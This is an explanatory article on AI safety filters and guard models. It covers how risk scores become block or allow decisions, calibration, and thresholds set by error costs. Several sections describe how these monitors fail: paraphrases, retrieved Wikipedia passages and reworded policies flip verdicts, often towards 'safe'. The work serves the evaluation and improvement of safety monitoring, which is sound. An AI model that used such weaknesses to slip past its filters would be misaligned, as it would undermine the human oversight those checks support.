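# Safety filter decisions near the threshold: why they flip, and when to send cases to human review

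## How a risk score becomes a decision to allow, block or review

A safety filter is a program that inspects text, or an action that an AI system is about to take, and decides whether to allow it. Online platforms run these filters on posts and private messages, and chatbot companies run them on users' messages and the chatbot's replies. A typical filter gives each input a risk score, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the input is to be harmful. The filter blocks the input if the score reaches a set threshold and allows it otherwise.

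Scores vary smoothly, but a threshold turns them into one of two decisions. With a threshold of 0.5, a request that scores 0.49 is allowed and one that scores 0.51 is blocked, even though the filter rated them almost the same. When the two are different wordings of the same request, with the same correct label, the change in decision is called a flip.

### From a request to a score

*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) uses the request "How can I figure out the pin code to a phone?" as an example of a harmful prompt, though someone locked out of their own phone might type the same words. Granite Guardian is IBM's family of guard models, which judge whether another model's input or output is safe. The filter inserts the request into a fixed template that also contains a definition of the risk and an instruction to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the request is harmful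 under that definition.

A filter could stop at the one-word answer, but then its operator would have no threshold to adjust, a limitation that Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) points out in some earlier guards. Most guard models therefore use the probabilities behind the answer. Before a language model writes a token (a word or a piece of one), it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more probable token. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, trained their model to open its output with either "safe" or "unsafe" and read the score off the probability of that first token. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the general formula, in which $z$ is the logit of each label token:

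$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

If the phone request produces a logit of 2.0 for "unsafe" and 1.5 for "safe", the risk score is 0.62. The score depends only on the difference between the two logits. Equal logits give 0.5, and a lead of 3 for "unsafe" gives 0.95. The formula also leaves out every token except the two labels, so a model that assigns 60% probability to "unsafe" and 30% to "safe" gets the same score, 0.67, as a model that assigns them 1% and 0.5% and the remaining 98.5% to other tokens.

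Developers vary this method. Padhi and colleagues add up the probabilities of the spelling variants of "Yes" and of "No" among the 20 most probable tokens, then compare the two totals. *ShieldGemma* adds two adjustable constants to the formula, both of which can pull scores towards 0.5, though they were switched off in its published tests. The guard in *FlexGuard* (2026) writes out its risk score as a number. The Polish-language filter in *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) uses a small classification layer instead of label tokens, and outputs separate scores for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. When a filter has several category scores but needs one, developers commonly take the maximum, so a single category over the threshold is enough to block.

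A filter that checks an answer while the chatbot is still writing it gets a new score at every token. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) notes that a single threshold on those scores fires on isolated spikes, while a rule that waits for a long run of high scores cannot fire on a short harmful answer. Its rule fires on either one token with a very high score or two in a row above a lower threshold, and the verdict doesn't change after that.

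### From a score to an action

With a threshold of 0.5, the filter blocks the phone request, which scored 0.62. The request's margin, the distance between its score and the threshold, is 0.12. With a threshold of 0.7, the filter allows the same request, with a margin of 0.08. Padhi and colleagues use 0.5 in their evaluations and leave the choice of threshold in practice to whoever deploys the model.

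A service can score messages accurately and still recommend the wrong action. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, audited Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and similar harms and returns both a risk score and a recommended action. In a set of 236 synthetic English messages about gambling, every harmful message scored higher than every harmless one. This gave a ROC-AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen harmful message outscores a randomly chosen harmless one) of 1.000. Some threshold would therefore have sorted that set without a mistake, but the service's recommended actions missed 14.4% of the harmful messages.

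### Counting the errors

A filter can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless input that it blocks or flags, and a false negative is a harmful input that it allows. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the filter catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it blocks. Precision is the share of blocked inputs that are harmful. Unlike the other two measures, it depends on how common harmful inputs are.

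Suppose a filter with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% receives 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 (1%) are harmful. It blocks 900 of the harmful requests and misses 100. It also blocks 2% of the 99,000 harmless requests, or 1,980. Only 900 of its 2,880 blocks are correct, so its precision is 31%. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the same filter would have a precision of 98%.

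The table shows the same 100,000 requests with the threshold moved in either direction. The recall and false positive rates in the first and last rows are invented for illustration.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful caught | Harmful missed | Harmless blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 95% | 5% | 950 | 50 | 4,950 | 16% |
| Original | 90% | 2% | 900 | 100 | 1,980 | 31% |
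| Higher | 75% | 0.5% | 750 | 250 | 495 | 60% |

Raising the threshold can only turn blocks into passes, so wrongful blocks fall or stay the same, and missed harm rises or stays the same. Precision usually improves, but this isn't guaranteed.

Lowering a threshold to catch more harmful requests can block many more harmless ones. *CT0* (2026) tested a fast filter on 2,000 disguised harmful requests and 210 harmless ones written in a similar style. Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 raised recall from 88.9% to 95.5% and the false positive rate from 6.7% to 16.2%. If those rates held on traffic with 1% harmful requests, the lower threshold would catch 66 more harmful requests per 100,000 and block 9,405 more harmless ones, about 140 for each extra harmful request caught. The increase in blocked harmless requests would probably be smaller on ordinary traffic, since most harmless requests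 look nothing like an attack.

Wróbel and colleagues corrected a threshold setting that had made their smaller model flag text about crime too readily. Precision on real user prompts rose from 67% to 78%, while recall on a benchmark made up almost wholly of crime-related prompts fell from 70% to 56%. They attribute the whole difference to the threshold, but ROC-AUC on that benchmark also fell, from 0.974 to 0.959. Changing a single threshold cannot change ROC-AUC, so something else may also have differed between the two tests.

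When harm is rare, even a very good filter can have low precision. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a hypothetical 100,000 interactions, of which 0.1% are attacks. A defence that stops 90% of the attacks and lets 99.9% of harmless interactions pass has a precision of only 47.4%. In Tuzhykov's audit, the detector for social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) had a precision of 95.7% on balanced English data. With its recall of 92.5% and false positive rate of 4.3%, its precision would be about 18% if one message in a hundred were harmful. Three of the six detectors made no false positives on the English set, but each was tested on fewer than 120 harmless cases, so its true false positive rate could be as high as 3.2%.

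A filter's false positive rate also depends on the prompts it is tested on. *Exstill* (2026) compared its own guard with several rivals, three of which flagged 17.8% to 29.2% of one set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and 72.7% to 90.5% of a harder set. Rankings can also change with the traffic. *Baszta* (2026) notes that a guard that flags many things can score well on test sets full of harmful text and do badly on live traffic, where little is harmful. It cites a precision of 11.4% for one small Qwen3Guard model on real Polish prompts, against 77.7% for Bielik Guard. Part of such a gap may come from different definitions of harm, since a guard with a wider list of harms can correctly apply its own policy to flag a prompt that the test counts as harmless.

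### What a score of 0.8 means

A score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies. Out of 100 requests that score 0.8, about 80 should be harmful. If only 55 are, the score is overconfident by 25 percentage points. Expected calibration error, the standard summary, is computed by grouping decisions into bins by stated probability, measuring the gap between stated and actual accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more decisions.

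Calibration lets an operator estimate a filter's errors without knowing the true labels. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, add up the expected errors case by case. Blocking an input with a calibrated score of $p$ adds $1-p$ expected false positives, and allowing it adds $p$ expected false negatives. Ten inputs blocked at a score of 0.8 should therefore include about two false positives. If the filter is overconfident, this estimate is too low. Liu and colleagues found that overconfidence is common. In several of the guard models they tested, most predictions had a stated probability between 90% and 100%.

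Calibration also depends on what share of inputs are harmful. Suppose half the requests in a test set are harmful, and 90% of the requests that score 0.9 are harmful, which is odds of 9:1. If only 1% of live requests are harmful and the requests are otherwise similar, the odds at that score fall by a factor of 99, to 1:11, so only about 8% of requests with that score are harmful. Some scores estimate something other than the probability of harm. Wróbel and colleagues trained their filter to predict the share of annotators who would put a text in a category, so a score of 0.66 for hate means the filter predicts that about two-thirds of volunteer annotators would label the text as hate.

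### Confidence and margin

Confidence is a system's estimate of how likely its decision is to be correct. For a filter with two classes, it is often the larger of the two class probabilities, $\max(s, 1-s)$. Risk scores of 0.05 and 0.95 both give a confidence of 0.95, the first that the content is safe and the second that it is harmful. This kind of confidence measures the score's distance from 0.5, while the margin measures its distance from the threshold, so they measure the same distance only when the threshold is 0.5.

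With a threshold of 0.3, a request that scores 0.31 has a confidence of 0.69 and a margin of 0.01, so a tiny drop in its score would reverse the block. A request that scores 0.50 has the lowest possible confidence but a margin of 0.20. An operator who looks for fragile decisions by low confidence will pick the second request, although the first is more fragile. *ShieldGemma* uses "margin" differently, for the distance from 0.5, when choosing examples for people to label. Padhi and colleagues made a similar selection by taking the cases where the larger class score was lowest.

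The difference has practical effects in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a filter for Bangla prompts that uses both quantities. It refuses a prompt if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43. Otherwise, it asks for review if the prompt's uncertainty, 1 minus the largest class probability, is at least 0.45, and allows the prompt if not. A prompt with 0.42 on "unsafe" and 0.58 on a single harmless class is 0.01 below the refusal threshold, but its uncertainty is only 0.42, so it passes without review. Under these settings, no prompt whose probability is split between "unsafe" and one other class can reach review, because an uncertainty of at least 0.45 would require at least 0.45 on "unsafe", which is enough for refusal.

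### The third action

In Muric and Minton's scheme, the filter decides alone when the score is below a lower threshold or above an upper one, and sends cases in between to a person for review. This middle step can also be automatic. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a filter that allows requests scoring below 0.3 and blocks those scoring 0.9 or above. For the rest, it lets the chatbot draft an answer, scores the draft, and releases it if that second score is below 0.5. The phone request, which scored 0.62, would go through this middle step, and the outcome would depend on what the chatbot wrote.

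A middle category can also represent disagreement over the rules rather than doubt about a case. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard with the labels "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", where "controversial" covers content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the policy in force. An operator can count controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The better mode depends on the benchmark. On one benchmark of user prompts, the 4-billion-parameter version had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 82.8 in loose mode and 69.5 in strict mode. On another, it scored 76.3 in loose mode and 90.8 in strict mode.

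There are four main views on how to handle inputs near the threshold. One is that a single threshold is enough, provided the operator sets it according to how much harm each kind of error does. Another is to improve the score, so that harmless rewording changes it less and its probabilities match how often inputs are actually harmful. A third is to send uncertain cases to human reviewers, and a fourth is to send them first to a stronger, more expensive automated check and give reviewers only the cases it can't resolve. The disagreement is largely about two factual questions. One is whether low confidence identifies the decisions that are wrong or likely to flip, since a filter that is confidently wrong won't send the case for review. The other is whether human reviewers decide these cases better than the filter does, since many of them are hard for people too.

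## Why small changes to an input reverse the decision

A rewording reverses a decision when it moves the risk score across the threshold. A flip is therefore more likely when the score starts close to the threshold and when changes in wording move it further.

A guard model computes its logits from tokens, so rewording a sentence can change its score even when the meaning stays the same. Pinneri and Louizos (2025) note in *Guarding the Meaning* that developers train guard models on labelled examples, with no mechanism to make different wordings of the same content score alike.

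### The chance that one input flips

Movements are easier to compare in log-odds than in scores. The log-odds of a score $s$ is $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$. For a guard that takes its score from two label tokens, the log-odds is the difference between their logits. The phone request, with logits of 2.0 and 1.5, has log-odds of 0.5. A score threshold of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, so the request's margin in log-odds is also 0.5.

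Suppose that each rewording adds a random amount to the log-odds, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If $m$ is the margin in log-odds, then

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. An input exactly on the threshold flips half the time. The table uses a threshold of 0.5 and $\sigma = 0.4$, a value chosen for illustration. Its last column assumes that the ten rewordings move the score independently.

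| Risk score | Margin in log-odds | Chance that one rewording flips it | Chance that at least one of ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 31% | 97% |
| 0.62 (the phone request) | 0.50 | 11% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.000002% | 0.00002% |

The probability that a rewording reverses the decision falls very quickly as the score moves away from the threshold. Under this model, rewording would almost never reverse a block at a score of 0.90, but a handful of rewordings would reverse one at 0.55.

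Decisions can flip at different rates even when their scores are the same distance from the threshold. A score of 0.55 is 0.05 above a threshold of 0.5, and the decision flips 31% of the time. A score of 0.95 is also 0.05 above a threshold of 0.9, but its margin in log-odds is larger, at 0.75, and the decision flips only 3% of the time.

### The share of all traffic that flips

An operator usually wants to know how many decisions would change across the whole service. Take a rewording that lowers the log-odds by 0.3. It flips exactly those inputs that lay less than 0.3 above the threshold. If inputs are spread fairly evenly over that short stretch, their share of traffic is 0.3 times the density of inputs at the threshold. An upward movement does the same to inputs just below. Averaging over movements of every size gives

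$$\text{flip rate} \approx f(t) \times E|\varepsilon|$$

where $f(t)$ is the density of traffic at the threshold, per unit of log-odds, and $E|\varepsilon|$ is the average size of a movement. For normal noise the average size is about $0.8\sigma$.

Suppose 2% of traffic scores between 0.45 and 0.55. That range covers 0.40 units of log-odds, so the density is 0.05 per unit. With $\sigma = 0.4$, the average movement is 0.32, so about 1.6% of decisions (0.05 × 0.32) flip when users reword their inputs once. Halving either the density or the average movement halves the flip rate.

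A filter can have a low flip rate overall even if small changes reverse its decision about half the time for inputs nearest the threshold. An operator can reduce flips without changing the filter by moving the threshold to a range where few inputs score. Rescaling the scores does not reduce flips. For example, halving every log-odds pulls the scores towards 0.5, but it also halves the effect of each input change on the log-odds, so with a threshold of 0.5 the same inputs flip.

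The approximation works only when score changes are small. If a rewording can move a score from one end of the scale to the other, the density of scores at the threshold is a poor predictor of how many inputs will flip.

### Paraphrases of the same answer

Pinneri and Louizos measured flips in six guard models that check a chatbot's answers. They had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answer prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for testing hate-speech detection. The same model then paraphrased each answer and discarded any paraphrases it judged to have a different meaning. The guards scored all the answers and remaining paraphrases, with a threshold of 0.5.

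The table shows the percentage of original answers that had at least one paraphrase with the opposite decision, grouped by the original's risk score. The guards in this study output safety scores, which are converted here to risk scores.

| Guard model | Risk score up to 0.25 | Between 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.75 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.25% | 83% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.80% | 77% | 75% |
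| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 0.06% | 24% | 60% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 0.77% | 49% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.58% | 50% | 39% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.49% | 51% | 53% |

The first two columns fit the noise model because answers in the middle range flip often and answers with a low risk score almost never do. A set counts as flipped if any of its paraphrases flips, so these rates are higher than the chance that a given paraphrase flips, and they would rise with more paraphrases per set.

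The model above does not fit the last column. At a score of 0.75, it predicts a flip in 3% of sets of ten paraphrases, and at 0.90 a set would need tens of millions of paraphrases to have a 50% chance of a flip. A larger $\sigma$ would raise the predicted flip rates in the last column, but it would also raise those in the first column unless the answers there scored much further from the threshold.

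Part of the explanation may be that very few answers had a high risk score. Pinneri and Louizos report percentages without counts, but the percentages look like fractions of small numbers. They also split the answers at 0.5, and for Llama Guard 3 8B, 59.09% of the answers on the unsafe side flipped, which matches 13 out of 22 (or 26 out of 44). With 22 answers, the true rate could plausibly be from 39% to 77%. In contrast, the 0.06% rate in the first column requires at least 1,500 or so answers. Their average flip rate for Llama Guard 3 8B, 44.5%, is the unweighted mean of the rates in the three ranges. If these counts are about right, only around 1% of all the answers flipped.

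A small sample can't explain the whole gap, since even 39% is far above the 0.54% of answers on the safe side that flipped. Selection is another likely cause. The guards rate most of these answers as safe in most wordings, but occasionally an original's wording scores high. That puts the original in the high-risk group, while its paraphrases get the usual low scores. The reverse is rare, because few answers usually score high.

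The results for Granite Guardian 3.1 8B support this reading. On the unsafe side of 0.5, 80% of its answers flipped, but only 60% of those at 0.75 and above did, so more than 80% of those between 0.5 and 0.75 must have flipped. The flip rate for the whole middle range, from 0.25 to 0.75, was 24%, so the rate between 0.25 and 0.5 must have been below 24%. Noise that pushes scores up and down equally would not produce such different flip rates on the two sides of the threshold.

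Because of this selection, many of the flips in the last column probably correct a mistake. For example, one guard gave the harmless refusal "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a risk score of 0.59, but gave the equally harmless "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.02. The scores differ by 4.3 units of log-odds, more than ten times the standard deviation in the table of flip probabilities.

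Some of the paraphrases also change the meaning. In one example, Llama Guard 3 8B gives "Don't let anyone in" a risk score of 0.79 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" a score of 0.10, but the second sentence allows authorised people in. Pinneri and Louizos tested their equivalence check on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, and only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning by those ratings. About three-quarters of the pairs in that test were not equivalent, so the check is probably more reliable on deliberate paraphrases. Even so, some flips will be correct responses to a real difference in meaning.

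Scores still jump widely when people write the sentences. In a set of refusals that Pinneri and Louizos had people write and verify, Llama Guard 3 8B gave "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" an average risk score of 0.02 across many prompts, but on at least one prompt its score differed from that of a standard refusal by 0.99. Most score differences in this set are tiny and a few span almost the whole scale. No single normal distribution can reproduce this pattern.

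The size of the movement also depends on the kind of rewording. When Pinneri and Louizos had the answers rewritten as Shakespearean English, legalese, melodrama or pirate talk, the share of answers with a low risk score that flipped from passed to flagged rose from under 1% to between 6% and 49%, depending on the guard.

There are two kinds of flip. In the first, an input already scores close to the threshold, and a small change in score carries it across. The margin predicts these flips, and the density formula estimates their number. In the second, one wording scores far from others with the same meaning and reverses a decision that had a wide margin. If an operator sent every answer between 0.25 and 0.75 to review, this would catch most flips of the first kind but miss the second kind.

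### Identical inputs

Some decisions change even when the input stays the same, and one cause is sampling. A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most probable token.

Rounding can also flip a decision. Servers process many requests at once, and the mix can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the last digits of the logits. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks. In a model that writes an explanation before its verdict, one different word early on can lead to a different verdict. A guard that takes its score from a single token should be much less affected, since rounding flips the decision only when the score is almost exactly at the threshold.

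*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured flip rates in general-purpose models that grade other models' answers, a task similar to filtering. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate over repeated trials from 13.3% to 2.8%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 13.9% to 7.9%. At a temperature of 0, GPT-4.1-mini still gave inconsistent verdicts on 7 of 29 questions.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested models as safety judges, which label the record of an AI agent's actions as safe or unsafe under a written policy. They gave each judge the same input three times at a temperature of 0 and compared the verdicts in pairs. The two verdicts differed in 0.7% of pairs for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, 5.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. The rate for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.6-sol was 6.3%, so a larger model was not necessarily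 more consistent. When they repeated the measurement later, the rate for Gemini 3 Flash had risen to 4.8%. They suspect that providers had updated some of the models in the meantime. If so, a judge's verdicts can change even when its name and input stay the same.

Chatbots' own refusals vary in a similar way. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times each at a temperature of 0. Another model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the chatbot, between 5% and 12% of prompts got more than one label. Some of this variation came from the labelling, which alone accounted for at least 9 of one model's 81 flips. These rates are not comparable with those of Weng and colleagues, because a prompt has more chances to flip over five runs than over two.

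In Larsen's data, decisions were least stable where the rule itself is unclear. A prompt counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 runs, at various temperatures, agreed on a label. By that measure, 89% of the prompts about copyrighted text were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Flips of the first kind would produce this pattern if requests with no clear rule tend to fall near the model's boundary between refusing and complying.

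Averages can hide flipped verdicts. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) had a safety judge score the same outputs three times and found that the average scores hardly changed. But if 2% of verdicts flip from safe to unsafe and another 2% flip from unsafe to safe, the average stays the same even though 4% of cases have a new verdict.

### Documents added to the context

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they look up documents and add them to the prompt with the user's question. A filter that checks the full prompt therefore also judges pages of unrelated text. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson et al., 2025) tested whether this text changes the verdict by comparing five filters' verdicts on 6,795 harmful questions, each with and without five Wikipedia passages attached. Three of the filters were versions of Llama Guard, and the other two were OpenAI's open models GPT-oss-20B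 and GPT-oss-120B, prompted to act as guards.

On average, the passages flipped 10.9% of the verdicts on questions, with a range of 3% to 24%. About 72% of these flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, so the filters missed more harmful questions than before. The team also had the filters judge 54,179 chatbot answers, showing them the question with or without the passages. Adding the passages flipped 8.4% of these verdicts on average. The researchers checked a sample of 150 of those flips by hand and found that 64% replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one.

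A filter's stability on questions did not carry over to answers. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable of the five filters on questions but the least stable on answers. Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate on questions but the lowest of the three Llama Guards on answers.

The length and relevance of the added passages explain little of why decisions flip. Adding one passage caused most of the flips, and going from one to ten caused few more for most filters. Random passages caused fewer flips than relevant ones in some filters and more in others.

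She and colleagues also tried 1,569 harmless questions, chosen because they sound harmful. Around 14% of the verdicts on questions flipped, but only a third of these flips undid a correct decision. Most flips in both sets went from unsafe to safe, 72% on the harmful questions and about 67% on the harmless ones. The encyclopedia text seems to push verdicts towards "safe" whatever the question is, which causes errors on harmful questions and often corrects them on harmless ones.

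The noise model can include such a pull as a fixed shift added to the random movement. Suppose the passages lower every log-odds by 0.5 on average, with $\sigma = 0.4$ as before. The phone request, 0.5 above the threshold, now flips half the time instead of 11%. A request 0.5 below the threshold flips only 0.6% of the time. The shift has the same effect as raising the threshold, with more missed harm and fewer wrongful blocks. It can't be the only effect of the passages, since about three in ten flips went the other way.

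Two simple remedies had little success. Letting GPT-oss-120B reason for longer lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on questions and 1.5 on answers. Telling the filters to ignore the retrieved documents reduced flips in several of them, but in four of the five, a larger share of the remaining flips on questions were for the worse. The study's flip rates are raw counts, so they might include some flips that would have occurred on a second run of the same input, particularly in the GPT-oss models, which reason before they answer.

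### A reworded policy

A judge's input also includes the policy it applies, and different teams will word the same rule differently. Weng and colleagues kept each agent's record fixed and reworded the policy by changing the sentence structure, replacing words with synonyms, or moving exceptions from the middle of a rule to the front. They used a rewrite only if three annotators agreed that it preserved the policy's meaning on six points, such as its scope and exceptions.

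The table shows excess flips in percentage points, calculated as the flip rate when the wording changes minus the rate at which identical runs disagree. This subtraction separates the effect of the wording from ordinary variation between runs.

| Judge | Disagreement between identical runs | Excess flips, all three rewrites | Excess flips, exceptions moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 | 2.7 |
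| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The judges respond to changes in the policy's meaning. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, all but one of them from unsafe to safe. But moving an exception without altering it also flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the normal variation between runs. In one case, an agent had republished an article on public health. Human annotators labeled this safe, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did too in all three runs. After words in the policy were replaced with synonyms, the model classified the same action as unsafe and gave copyright as the reason.

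Some of the rewrites arguably change the meaning of the input. The paper's example of a synonym change replaces "verified authorization" with "confirmed consent", which a lawyer might not accept as the same condition.

The subtraction can also understate the effect of rewording, because independent sources of noise combine in the noise model as the square root of the sum of their squares. If identical runs disagree 6.3% of the time and rewording alone would flip 3% of verdicts, the two together flip about 7.0%, an excess of only 0.7 points. Weng and colleagues also compare each reworded run with the majority verdict of three runs, which is steadier than a single run, so the excess can be negative. The result for GPT-5.6-sol is therefore compatible with a modest sensitivity to wording, hidden by its high variation between runs.

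A judge's sensitivity also depends on the policy. Under a second policy with a different structure, the excess for GPT-5.4-mini rose from 1.1 to 6.1 points, the highest of the four judges retested, while the excess for Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 3.6 to 0.5. Adding an irrelevant version number and review date flipped between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts in the four smaller judges, before subtracting variation between runs. About four in five of those flips went towards "unsafe", the opposite direction to the Wikipedia passages.

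If most flips came from cases near the threshold, they should fall mainly on cases that are hard to judge. Weng and colleagues tested this on ASSEBench, a set of agent records that people labelled once under a strict standard and once under a lenient one. They called a case clear if the two labels agreed and ambiguous if they differed. Depending on the judge, 18% to 43% of all flips occurred on clear cases under a rewrite with the same meaning. Without the rewrites that moved exceptions, the range was 15% to 34%. These shares would probably be higher in practice, because the team deliberately oversampled ambiguous cases, which make up only about 10% of ASSEBench.

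Cases that people find clear were about as likely to flip as cases they find ambiguous. The excess flip rate was 2.7 points on clear cases and 3.8 on ambiguous ones for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3 and 4.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 3.7 and 3.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

This suggests that a judge's boundary lies in a different place from where people start to hesitate. The noise model could still be right, because these judges output a verdict without a score, so nobody can tell how close a case was to the judge's own boundary. The boundary also differs between judges. For any two of the four smaller judges, less than a fifth of the cases that flipped in either flipped in both.

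## One threshold, placed by the cost of each error

The simplest response to flips is to accept them. The operator sets one threshold, lets the filter decide every case, and judges the filter by the total harm its errors cause. A flip at the threshold then counts as one more possible error, usually a minor one.

The practical argument for full automation is volume and speed. Users of Facebook and Instagram produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content in three months, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), and a chatbot's users expect an answer within seconds. A single threshold also applies the same rule to everyone and gives auditors one number to inspect. If the risk score is calibrated and the operator knows the cost of each kind of error, no other rule based on that score alone has a lower expected cost than a threshold set from those costs.

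### Deriving the threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that an input is harmful, $c_{FP}$ the cost of blocking a harmless input, and $c_{FN}$ the cost of allowing a harmful one. Blocking has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$, and allowing has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$. Blocking is the cheaper choice, or ties, when $(1-p)\,c_{FP} \le p\,c_{FN}$, which rearranges to

$$p \ge t^* = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

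The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If they are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If a missed harm costs nine times as much as a false block, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10, and the filter blocks some inputs that are probably harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

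The formula can also be used to work out from a threshold how an operator weighs the two errors. With a calibrated score, an operator who sets the threshold at 0.9 treats a false block as nine times worse than a missed harm, and one who leaves it at 0.5 treats them as equally bad. According to *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, in the documentation of the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, the library's default of 0.5 is probably not the best choice for a given task.

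The cost of each error is how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one. Elkan warns that it is easy to measure the two costs from different baselines. An operator would make this mistake by counting what an answer is worth to the user twice, once as a cost of blocking and again as a benefit of allowing.

### What a flip costs

The difference between the two expected costs is how much choosing wrongly adds to the expected cost, and it equals $(c_{FP} + c_{FN})$ times the margin. With costs of 1 and 9, it is ten times the margin. Costs in the table are in units of one false block.

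| Probability of harm | Expected cost of allowing | Expected cost of blocking | Extra cost of the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 1.08 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 4.50 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| 0.90 | 8.10 | 0.10 | 8.00 |

If a rewording flips a decision from block to allow, the expected cost rises by 0.20 at $p = 0.12$ and by 8.0, forty times as much, at $p = 0.90$.

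The noise model gives a total for all the flips near the threshold. Larger movements flip more inputs and also flip costlier ones, since the flipped inputs lie on average half the movement's size from the threshold. The total therefore grows with the square of the movement:

$$\text{extra cost per input} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, f(t^*)\,(c_{FP}+c_{FN})\,t^*(1-t^*)\,\sigma^2$$

With the density and noise used earlier (0.05 per unit of log-odds and $\sigma = 0.4$), 1,600 of every 100,000 decisions flip, and together they do as much harm as 360 false blocks. Just 45 flips at $p = 0.90$ would do the same harm. An operator who accepts this reasoning should worry less about requests that score near the threshold and more about wordings that score far from other wordings with the same meaning.

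A flip at the threshold barely changes the expected cost, because both decisions are about equally bad. At $p = 0.10$ the expected cost is 0.90 whichever way the filter decides, the highest for any input under this rule. A reviewer who always knew the right answer would therefore save the most on these cases, before subtracting what the operator pays for the review.

Appeals can correct some individual mistakes without anyone reviewing every borderline case. They also change the best threshold, which falls from 0.10 to 0.05 if appeals halve the average cost of a false block from 1 to 0.5. But people can appeal only if they know the filter blocked them, and a missed harm comes to light only if somebody reports it.

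### When the score is not a probability

The formula needs the real probability of harm, and many filters don't supply it. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose language models as filters on about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful. All six were overconfident. The best correction was to divide each model's log-odds by a constant, which ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 across the models.

For these models, a threshold of 0.10 on the uncorrected score corresponds to a corrected probability of between 0.31 and 0.44. An operator who chose 0.10 because they considered a missed harm nine times worse than a false block would in effect treat it as one to two times worse. Hu reports that the correction changes no decisions, but this holds only for a fixed threshold of 0.5, where the log-odds are 0 before and after the division.

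When harm is rare, the error goes the other way. If 1% of live requests are harmful, the earlier base-rate adjustment puts the chance of harm below 1% for inputs with the same uncorrected score of 0.10. Blocking them would make sense only if missing a harmful input were over 100 times as bad as a false block.

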